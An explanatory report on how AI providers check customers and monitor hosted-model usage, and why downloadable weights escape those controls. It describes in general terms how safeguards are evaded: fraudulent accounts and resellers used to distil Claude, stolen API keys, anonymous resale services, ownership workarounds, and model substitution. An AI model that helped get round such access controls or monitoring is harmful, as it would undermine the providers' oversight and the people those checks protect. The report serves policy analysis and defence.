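# Customer checks and usage monitoring for hosted AI models, and why they do not reach downloadable weights

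## Hosted models, downloadable weights and the idea of knowing the customer

AI companies use customer checks and usage monitoring to control who uses their models and for what. A company may ask a customer for identity documents, scan requests for signs of misuse, or close an account. These measures work because the model runs on computers that the company controls. Some developers instead publish their models for anyone to download, and whoever downloads a model can run it wherever they choose.

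Downloading a model means copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers controlled by a provider, the company that runs the model and answers customers' requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. A model can be both hosted and open-weight. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, has sold hosted access to its v3 model while also giving the weights away, so it can check only the customers who use its servers.

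### The path of a request

A small firm that uses a hosted model to draft replies to complaints sends its requests through an API, the interface that connects its software to the model. The firm has to open an account before its first request, which gives the provider its first chance to turn it away. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had published by May 2026 and found that all four companies tie requests to an authenticated account. OpenAI allowed customers more use as their payments passed thresholds from $5 to $1,000. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect identity documents and biometric data, but only in defined circumstances.

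Each request then arrives with a key, a secret string that identifies the account. The provider's server checks that the key is valid, that the account may use this model from this region, and that the firm has not exceeded its quota. Anthropic, for example, allowed 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier and 4,000 in Tier 4. The server rejects any request that fails one of these checks, and the provider does not need to read the prompt to make them.

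The next checks apply to content. A classifier, which is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless, may read the prompt before the main model does. The main model may also refuse to answer, as it was trained to do. Another classifier may read the answer and cut it off partway. Ansari's survey shows that providers divide this work differently. Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers. Google lets customers set the blocking threshold for four categories of harm, but they cannot adjust other filters, such as the one for child sexual abuse material. An adjustable filter helps an honest business keep harmful content out of its product, but it does little to stop a customer who means harm.

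The provider returns the answer to the firm with a count of the text processed, which it uses for billing. The provider may also keep a copy of the exchange. OpenAI kept logs for abuse monitoring for 30 days by default, with exceptions for approved customers. Such records make usage monitoring possible, in which automated systems and people review requests, answers and account behaviour to find misuse. Later review can reveal a pattern across hundreds of requests that look innocent one at a time. If it does, the provider can slow down, suspend or close the account.

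Even on its own servers, a provider can't always tell who is using a model or whether they are misusing it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists stolen and leaked keys among the risks of APIs. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from its owner. Requests may also come through a reseller, a business that buys access and passes it on to users the provider does not see. Classifiers also miss some misuse and flag some harmless use as misuse. The second kind of mistake, called a false positive, harms honest customers.

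### The same request on a downloaded copy

If the firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it in its own office, the prompt travels from one program to another on the same machine. There is no account, key or quota, and nobody outside the firm has a record of the exchange. The firm can install a filter if it wants one, and can later remove it.

The firm may have good reasons for the move, and Solaiman and colleagues mention privacy for sensitive data, a model version that does not change without notice, and freedom to adapt the model by training it further (fine-tuning). The main obstacle is hardware. By their estimate in early 2025, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, while a small model derived from DeepSeek's work ran on a personal computer. Renting machines from a cloud company avoids the upfront cost. The cloud company can then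 ask the firm questions, but while it knows the firm is renting computers, it may not see what the firm types.

Set side by side, the two arrangements show what hosting gives a provider:

- the power to decide who gets in;
- the power to see what they do;
- the power to stop a request;
- the power to withdraw access later.

These powers depend on one another. A ban achieves little if the provider cannot recognise the banned person when they return, and a provider that cannot see how its model is used has no grounds for a ban. The powers also all depend on the provider's control of the weights, which it gives up by publishing them.

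Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, made the same distinction for AI chips. They argued that a country cannot take back a chip it has exported or control its use, whereas a company renting out computing power over the internet can shut it off at any time. Weights are even harder to recall than chips, since a holder can copy them at almost no cost.

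### What banks do

The idea of checking AI customers has a model in banking called know-your-customer (KYC), which means checking who customers are and what they intend, both before and during service. The American version is a useful comparison because its duties are specific.

A US bank starts by checking a customer's identity. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify the people who own and run it, its "beneficial owners". FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), guidance from the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, defines these as everyone who holds 25% or more of the company, directly or through other companies, plus one person with real control over it. Stakes held through different companies are added together, so someone with 20% through one firm and 16⅔% through another counts as an owner. The bank collects each person's name, date of birth, address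 and government identification number, and verifies their identity. It may rely on what the company's representative says unless it has reason to doubt it, so a convincing lie may go undetected.

Next the bank works out what activity is normal for this customer. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, calls the result a customer risk profile. According to guidance from the NCUA, which supervises credit unions, a bank that knows which transactions a customer is likely to make can better judge when one is suspicious. For example, a $200,000 transfer may be routine for a car dealer but very unusual for a student.

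Banks monitor an account for as long as it is open. The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a federal regulation, requires a bank to report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more to the Treasury, normally within 30 days of first detecting it. The bank must report the transaction even without proof of a crime if it is not the sort this customer would normally make and the bank, after looking into it, knows of no reasonable explanation. The bank may not tell the customer about the report. The law protects the bank from being sued over the report, and federal examiners check that the bank complies.

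Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, but so did evasion, as customers split up their transactions to stay under the reporting threshold. They cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022.

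### What AI providers have borrowed, and what they lack

AI providers have adopted the basic steps of know-your-customer (KYC) checks. They identify accounts, keep records, watch for misuse and cut customers off. Their identification is usually less thorough, and Ansari describes it as "not full regulatory KYC". A card payment links an account to someone who can pay, but it doesn't show who owns the company behind the account or what the company wants the model for. Without that knowledge, the provider has little basis for judging whether a request is unusual for that customer. For example, a question about a flaw in a widely used program may be routine from a security firm but suspicious from an account opened yesterday.

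The clearest gap is the duty to report, which a case in Canada made a public issue. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review flagged a ChatGPT user's descriptions of gun violence. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), about a dozen employees looked at the posts, and the company banned the account but decided that the activity did not meet its criteria for going to the police. On February 10, 2026, the same user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Fortune, 2026). Two of the four powers had worked as intended, since OpenAI saw the activity and withdrew access, but it was up to the company whether to report it. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, concludes that no clear legal framework requires AI companies to alert the authorities in such cases.

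A Canadian bill would change this only in part. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, introduced in June 2026, covers AI chatbots as well as social media. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) reports that companies would have to disclose their criteria and processes for notifying the police when a user poses a risk to others. This duty to disclose a policy is much weaker than the banks' duty to report the suspicious event itself. The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that the bill was still a proposal in late September.

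*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, by the law professor Diab, argues that they should not. Canadian law already requires banks to report suspicious transactions, but Diab thinks the comparison fails. People use chatbots to write crime fiction, play violent games and vent. A company that sees only the conversation has to guess which words signal real danger, while the police in Tumbler Ridge already knew about the user's mental health crises and the guns in the home. Diab expects that companies facing a legal penalty for not reporting would send the police many ambiguous reports, and that users would stop confiding in chatbots. Diab prefers voluntary standards, of the kind OpenAI promised the Canadian government in March 2026. Reports could go first to an expert body that sorts them, as bank reports do in Canada. Diab thinks this would mean fewer ambiguous reports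 reaching the police, but companies would still be scanning millions of private conversations.

The objection is strong for threats of violence, where the crime has not yet happened and the evidence is only what someone has said. It is weaker when the requests are themselves part of the offence, such as when a user directs an intrusion into someone else's network. In those cases the provider may have better evidence than anyone else.

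### Misuse, and the people behind it

The four kinds of misuse that matter most here are cyberattacks, work towards biological or chemical weapons, fraud, and copying a model through its answers. In 2023, Egan and Heim wrote that later models might make possible automated cyberattacks, bioweapons designed by non-experts, and persuasive deepfakes. Solaiman and colleagues pointed to malicious code that people had already generated with early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

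Requests about software flaws or viruses are often dual-use, serving defenders and attackers alike, so the text alone may not show whether a request is legitimate, and the customer's identity matters more. A fraudulent email can read exactly like an honest one. Tramèr and colleagues, cited in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026), showed in 2016 that API access can leak a model's capabilities. Copying a model involves collecting large numbers of its answers and training another model on them. Each request may be harmless on its own, so the provider's best evidence of copying is the volume and pattern of requests. A successful copy also escapes the provider's other controls, because it runs on somebody else's machine.

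How well customer checks and usage monitoring work depends on the user. A novice with a harmful aim needs the model to supply the skill they lack. They are likely to use an ordinary account and ask fairly plainly, and may not manage to set up a large model at home. A skilled criminal could do much of the work unaided and wants speed or scale. They can treat a closed account as a business expense and regain access with stolen credentials or through a careless reseller. A state-backed team has the money, staff and time to spread its work over many accounts and front companies, and it can afford the hardware to run an open-weight model itself.

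Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models, and judged thirteen adequate against a user of low capability, six against one of medium capability, three against the most capable and none against a state that runs models on its own servers. The three capability levels match the three kinds of user only loosely, since Ansari puts sophisticated criminal networks in the top group with intelligence services. The scores are one researcher's judgement, and a few of the methods are not yet in commercial use, so the steep decline is more informative than any single number.

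## Checking who the customer is

A novice, a criminal and a state-backed team all need an account to use a hosted model, even if the account belongs to someone else. Most of the evidence a provider can collect when someone opens an account shows only that the applicant controls something, such as an inbox or a bank card. An identity document and a live selfie tie the account to a particular person.

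| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | The applicant can read mail sent there | Who they are, and how many other addresses they have |
| Phone number | The applicant can receive a code on that number | Whether the number is really theirs |
| Payment card | Someone with a working card is paying | Whether the payer is also the user |
| Network address | Where the connection appears to come from | Where the user actually is |
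| Company registration | A company with that name and number exists | Who owns it, and whether the applicant works there |
| Identity document | A government issued it to a person with this name, face and date of birth | Whether the applicant is that person |
| Live selfie | Someone who looks like the photo took part in the check | Who uses the account tomorrow, and for what |

The cheaper checks do little to establish who a single applicant is. In July 2026 Okta, a company that sells login software, described more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video service from only 251 network addresses, some using throwaway email domains. The same weak evidence is more useful for spotting a group. A payment card reveals little about its owner's plans, but there is good reason to review forty accounts together if they all use the same card.

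Fraudulent sign-ups can come from the network addresses of ordinary households with no history of abuse, and Okta warns that blocking these addresses is risky because real customers use them too. Okta, which sells passkey support, recommends that AI providers require a passkey, a login credential tied to a device, because bots cannot easily produce passkeys in bulk. It has not yet seen a passkey in any sign-up fraud it tracks, though that may partly be because few services require one. Okta also accepts that a passkey won't stop a determined person from opening an account.

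### OpenAI's organisation check

OpenAI began asking API customers for identity documents in April 2025. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, verification required a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies. The 90-day limit meant that someone whose verified organisation had been banned could not immediately verify another with the same ID. They had to use another person's document or wait up to 90 days.

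An organisation had to pass the check to use particular models and features, but could use the rest of the API without it. According to a user's post in *FAQ*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, unverified organisations could not fine-tune the o4-mini model or show GPT-5's answers word by word as the model wrote them. The second restriction is a serious handicap for a company building a chat product. The same user complained that the verification service often failed and that support staff did not fix the failures.

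OpenAI has since widened the check. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, its current help page, distinguishes business verification from identity verification and explains that a customer may need either or both. For business verification, OpenAI may ask for:

- the organisation's legal name and address;
- a tax or registration number;
- its activities or intended use of OpenAI;
- proof that the applicant may act for it.

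OpenAI may compare the answers with official registers and screen the organisation for risk. This is closer to a bank's customer checks than a passport check alone would be, because OpenAI learns something about what the customer does as well as who applied.

The page no longer mentions 90 days. Instead, each person can verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify several may lose access. OpenAI refuses expired documents, photocopies, screenshots, digital driving licences, student cards and company badges. Staff can't override a result by hand or give further details about a decision, which is hard on honest applicants who are wrongly rejected, though they keep whatever access they had before.

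Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that the original scheme was a "baby step". She objected that OpenAI was verifying organisations rather than the individuals using the API, and that criminals can hijack a verified customer's credentials. She wanted companies to also look for abnormal behaviour in each account. Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe was more favourable, seeing the scheme as a simple way to track bad actors without building a new system. He compared it to cryptocurrency businesses' customer checks. Both may be right, since a check can be useful even though monitoring has to catch most of the misuse.

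### Anthropic's checks through Persona

Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, using an outside company, Persona. The user photographs a government ID and may also have to take a live selfie, which Persona compares with the photo on the ID. According to a June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user might see the request when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures.

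Company spokespeople described narrower checks than the help page does. One said that the checks applied to a small number of cases in which Anthropic saw signs of fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. In June another spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said that a privacy policy due to take effect on July 8 concerned a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. Anthropic wanted to let these users appeal instead of suspending them outright, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The help page and the spokespeople's statements are compatible if the page sets out what Anthropic may do and the spokespeople were describing what it was doing at the time. A user with a clean record could still be asked to verify their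 identity, since the help page allows for a request when they try to use a particular capability.

Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but only the physical originals. It refuses scans, screenshots, photocopies and photos of photos, as well as digital driving licences, temporary paper IDs and cards from employers, universities, libraries or banks. Refusing copies makes sense as a defence against stolen images, which are easier to obtain than a stolen passport. The rules also exclude some honest people, such as a driver with no passport whose replacement licence is still a temporary paper one.

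Anthropic can still ban a user who has just passed the check. Its listed reasons include repeated policy violations, being under 18 and having created the account from an unsupported location. A passport submitted to clear up one suspicion may therefore reveal a different violation, such as the user being under 18.

Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* recounts that the US government blocked foreign users from two new Anthropic models in June 2026. Most accounts had not gone through an identity check, and the company had no immediate way to verify identities, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

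Techzine also states, correctly, that the revised privacy policy does not apply to business customers. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the July 2026 changes, including a new category called "Verification Data", to the Free, Pro and Max plans. The changes do not cover Team and Enterprise plans or the Developer Platform, through which customers use the API. This does not show that Anthropic checks only consumers, because a privacy policy governs how a company handles personal data, not which customers it may check.

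Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business and API customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests "to verify Customer's identity and use of the Services". A later version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* includes instructions for organisations, which must supply a legal name, an address and a business registration number. The person completing the form needs a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie. Anthropic says it is rolling out both kinds of verification "for a few use cases". It can therefore check any business or API customer, but it has not announced a rule that they must all pass a document check before sending a request.

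### Where the customer is, and who owns it

Both companies also refuse customers based on their location. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and territories and warns that it may block or suspend the account of anyone who uses its API, or offers access to it, outside them. Checking network addresses is the obvious way to enforce such a rule, and it works against people who make no effort to hide their location.

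A company can get round a purely geographic rule by setting up a subsidiary abroad. In response, Anthropic introduced an ownership rule in September 2025, set out in its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The rule bars organisations controlled from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. A commentator quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called it the first formal, public prohibition of this kind by a major US AI company.

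Anthropic argued that such companies may face legal demands to share data or work with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. It also feared that they would use its models to build military applications or to catch up with American competitors. The rule is broad and treats a games studio the same as a defence contractor if both have a Chinese parent.

The rule is also harder to apply than a geographic one. Suppose a firm in Singapore is 60% owned by a company in Beijing. It fails Anthropic's test, but its card, network address and registration all point to Singapore. A US bank would have to ask the firm who its beneficial owners are, whereas Anthropic does not ask organisations for a list of owners. Its staff could look the firm up using the details it does ask for, but only some countries' company registers publish ownership.

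### Identity, purpose and the users behind a business

Even a perfect identity check would not reveal what a customer plans to do, such as write malicious code. Many people who misuse a model will have no record that a check could find. Others have no bad intentions when they are checked but change their minds later, or work for a respectable company and misuse its account.

Verifying a customer's identity makes a ban harder to escape, because the person can't simply return with a new email address. It may also deter casual wrongdoers, who know that the police could trace them through the provider. Providers have to ask about purpose separately. OpenAI's business check may include a question about intended use, and providers ask customers in security and biology for further evidence. Applicants can lie, but their answers give the provider something to compare with later behaviour, as a bank's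 risk profile does. An account that probes networks every night is more suspicious if its owner claimed to run a tutoring company.

The provider can usually identify its business customer but not that customer's users. Suppose a company builds a homework helper on a hosted model and attracts 10,000 users. All their requests reach the provider under the company's single API key. The provider may know the company's registration number and its director's face, but not which user asked about explosives. The division of legal responsibility also limits what the provider knows about users. ConductAtlas, which compares versions of companies' policies, reproduces an earlier Anthropic privacy policy under which the business was the "controller" of its users' personal data. This meant that the business decided how to handle the data and Anthropic processed it on the business's behalf.

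Buying access through a cloud company puts another business between the developer and the customer. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers who reached its models through Google's cloud, Anthropic could receive usage data, such as the volume of a customer's use, but that data excluded the content of requests. The terms also required customers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their own users followed the rules. In practice, this leaves much of the work to the customers, which range from banks with compliance departments to students working on small projects.

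Per-user identifiers partly solve this problem. The business gives each user a fixed code, normally a scrambled version of their account name, and attaches it to every request they make. OpenAI and Anthropic both provide a field for this code in their APIs. The provider does not learn the user's name, but it can see that all forty alarming requests in a week came from the same person. It can then ask the business to deal with that person, or block the code, without cutting off the other 9,999 users.

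This arrangement is weak because the provider has to rely on the business. If the homework helper lets anyone register with just an email address, a blocked user can sign up again and receive a new code. The provider also cannot use the codes to recognise the same person in two companies' apps, since each company makes its own. A business that wants to hide its users can leave the field empty or invent the codes.

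### Resellers and stolen credentials

Anonymity is a large part of what unauthorised resellers offer, along with low prices. Okta found discounts of 70% to 90% off subscription prices. Many of the services asked for no personal information and took payment in cryptocurrency. One English-language service charged 5% to 15% of the official price and had 881 users, and another had fewer than 1,000. The Chinese-language market appears to be much larger.

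Most demand for unofficial resellers probably comes from people without harmful aims. For *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched researchers' published code for these services. Of 92 projects connected with papers at two 2024 conferences, 21 used at least one. By searching for the same web addresses in other code, the team traced 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Peer-reviewed venues had accepted 116 of the papers. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where they could not buy some of the models directly. A regional restriction stops few of these people, who instead buy through an intermediary that hides them from the provider.

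The reseller is usually as hard to identify as the customer. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the team finished writing. A reseller can also read everything its customers type. Okta warns that resellers might leak or sell the prompts, so a user who avoids showing Anthropic a passport may expose their work to a stranger.

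Providers can't shut these services down alone. Okta reported the services it found to Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to deliver and protect their pages. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of one reseller's site, but by mid-July it had declined to act against a second address connected with it.

Some of the trade is in stolen access. Okta contacted one seller who claimed to have both API keys and login details for the AI video service. Another charged $40 for a newly created account and argued that it was safer than a hacked one, because providers were more likely to shut down hacked accounts. That seller turned out to have a history of defrauding customers, but the sales pitch suggests that buyers worry about losing stolen accounts. An identity check at sign-up does not stop a thief from using a stolen account, because the owner has already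 passed it. Limiting how long a credential lasts does help. A traditional API key can work until somebody cancels it, so Okta recommends replacing such keys with access tokens that expire soon after they are issued.

### Fraudulent accounts and the copying of Claude

The largest publicly documented failure of customer checks involved copying a model through its answers, which the industry calls distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. OpenAI had already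 told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

The exchanges averaged about 700 per account, which a busy programmer could produce in ordinary work, but they were unevenly distributed. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so its average must have been in the thousands. Anthropic blames commercial resellers for much of the access. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

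Anthropic eventually identified who was behind the activity, using evidence other than identity documents. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Request metadata led Anthropic to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies that had seen the same actors confirmed some of the findings. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the copying was still under way, and saw the company redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

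This account comes from Anthropic, which made the accusation and competes with all three companies. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips and uses the episode to argue for them. The level of detail makes the basic claim credible, but the figures cover only the activity that Anthropic detected. Afterwards the company tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest students and small firms use the same routes to get cheap or special access, so the tighter verification makes access harder for them too.

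### What a reseller's customer receives

A reseller's customers, in turn, can't see which model is answering them. Zhang and colleagues tested three of their 17 services, chosen for popularity, accessibility and range of models. They examined eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints (the connections through which customers reach each model). Their main method was to send a set of carefully chosen questions and compare the answers with those of known models. The answers from 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model but were unusually far from its normal pattern. On two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

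The reliability of the 45.83% figure depends on how often the tool wrongly flags an honest seller. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six endpoints they had set up themselves and found false alarms in 3% of decisions. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the same tool on 16 genuine endpoints and got five false alarms. At that rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce seven or eight failures, not far below the 11 that Zhang's team found. Fang's team was promoting a rival method and had to adapt the tool for the comparison, so its result may overstate the false alarm rate.

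Zhang's team also ran a separate statistical test, which found differences between the resellers' answers and the official ones for most of the combinations it covered. Performance was sometimes far worse. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three services. The fingerprints for that model were correct, and the team suspects that the sellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money. If so, a customer can receive the advertised model and still get much worse answers than they paid for.

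Fang and colleagues detect substituted models by asking about obscure facts. For each model, they find questions at the edge of its knowledge that it answers consistently, even if wrongly, and that other models tend to answer differently. They put these questions to the reseller and count the mismatched answers. Even the official model's answers sometimes vary, so they flag an endpoint only when it has more mismatches than this variation can plausibly explain. In a controlled test, the method caught all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints.

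In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms. Six of the seven were sold as Anthropic's Claude models. On one platform, answers sold as Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the reference answers 47.9% of the time, whereas the official model's own answers differed from each other only 4.3% of the time, a gap too large for routine variation to explain. Two of the other flags, with mismatches of 8.2% and 9.0%, were close to the threshold and are weak evidence on their own. A flag also doesn't identify the cause, which could be a substitute model or a change in how the reseller runs the real one.

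The two failure rates are not reliable estimates for the whole market, because neither team took a random sample and they tested different sellers and models. The teams also reached different conclusions about price. In Zhang's data, a higher price did not predict better accuracy. Fang's team compared cheap and expensive tiers on seven platforms and flagged the cheap version of Claude Opus 4.6 on five, but the expensive version on only one.

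Substitution matters for misuse because safeguards differ between models. Zhang and colleagues scored the harmfulness of answers obtained through resellers, and the scores ranged from somewhat below the official model's to nearly twice as high. If a reseller answers with an open-weight model without telling the customer, the request may never reach the company whose name is on the product, or that company's filters.

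### The privacy objection

Identity checks ask honest customers for information that, unlike a password, they can't change if it leaks. According to ThePrint, Anthropic's Verification Data may include an image of the ID, the details printed on it, a photo or video of the person and a "facial geometry template", a set of measurements of their face. In *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, Constantin (2026) presents the selfies and ID scans as a biometric privacy concern. Techzine notes that some jurisdictions class the face template as biometric data.

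SC Media reports that critics have also objected to how long Persona keeps data and to its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. The user who complained about OpenAI's check said Persona collected the documents there too, so one supplier may hold identity records for customers of two competing AI companies.

Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, argues that mandatory identity checks in general create stores of data for thieves to steal. His example is a breach in Flanders, reported in November 2026, in which an attacker took the data of about 1.2 million people in 82 municipalities from the server of a single service provider for recycling centres. The breach did not involve AI accounts, but it shows how much data one supplier can lose when many organisations give it their data.

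In its reply, Anthropic mostly describes limits on how the data is used. It says it does not train models on identity data or share it for marketing, and that Persona holds the ID and selfie on its own systems. Anthropic's staff can view the records there, for example to review an appeal, but do not copy them. The data is encrypted, and Anthropic promises to disclose it to outsiders only in response to valid legal process. Leaving the records with Persona avoids a second set of passport images at Anthropic, but it makes Persona's security more important.

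The promises are weaker on how long anyone keeps the data. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* pointed out that the help page gave no specific period. The June 2026 version committed Persona to deleting data in line with limits set by Anthropic and the law, but did not state those limits. The later version omits that sentence and refers to "fraud prevention partners" where the earlier one named only Persona. OpenAI's verification page covers documents and failed applications in detail but does not discuss storage.

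Users can sometimes refuse an identity check and accept a more limited service, as OpenAI allows. In June 2026 a developer posted a screenshot of ChatGPT asking for an ID and a live selfie video. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* presented this as a sign that such checks were spreading to ordinary users. One person replied to the post and suggested switching to a local model.

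## Vetted access for security and biology work

Some customers have good reason to accept an identity check, because passing it can get them a less restricted model. Security researchers and biologists often do dual-use work, and a provider that knows who they are and what they are working on can answer requests it would block from a stranger.

### The same request from two customers

Suppose a software company discloses a serious flaw in its product and releases a fix. A security engineer installs the fix and wants to test it by attacking their own server with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. An attacker looking for servers without the fix needs the same exploit and can ask for it in the same words. Refusing everyone would stop the engineer from testing the fix, while helping everyone would also give the attacker the exploit.

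OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the company handled a request in May 2026 for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. On an ordinary account, OpenAI's safeguards flagged the chat, or GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a script to check for affected versions. On an account approved under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

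A second request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refused, even on the approved account. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to be more permissive and offered to a smaller group, wrote the code and tried it on a local test server. The web address in the request did not show who owned the site or whether the owner had agreed to the test. OpenAI therefore has to rely on what it learned when it approved the customer, and on the customer's promise to attack only systems they have permission to test.

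### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to help them prepare their defences. Nolan (2026) reported the launch in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. The programme started with about 50 participants, who could search important software for flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

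In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The newcomers included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. Anthropic said at the time that a general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, and that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built them.

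A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the Mythos-class models, with safeguards that sent some high-risk security and biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, said that it was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might also go to the older model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

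Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (Claims Journal, 2026). Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of the partners.

Fixing the flaws has gone much more slowly. The security company VulnCheck tracks a separate set of 37,966 findings that Anthropic itself has reported. In November 2026, only 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. About four-fifths of the findings were not yet public, and the count would miss unrecorded fixes, but poor record-keeping alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In October,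 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security workers a single level of access to the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. The combined programme has three tiers, and Glasswing members are moving into the highest, Specialized Access. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's generally available models still block most cyber work to limit what attackers can do with them. Approved customers get looser safeguards and access to Mythos models.

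Two of the tiers allow penetration testing, in which a tester, with the owner's permission, attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming is a broader exercise in which testers imitate a real attacker. The rules below come from Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
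| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations with their own red team, and testing firms | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus proof of experience in security testing | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
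| User limit | None by default; individual approval covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Account security | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Data retention | Required unless the organisation has an exemption | Required unless the organisation has an exemption | Required unless the organisation has an exemption |

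An individual can get Defense Access with a photo ID, sometimes a selfie, and a description of their work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. To get Red Team Access, a company's own red team must show that the company runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current security certificate. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its skill through certifications, public research or a redacted test report.

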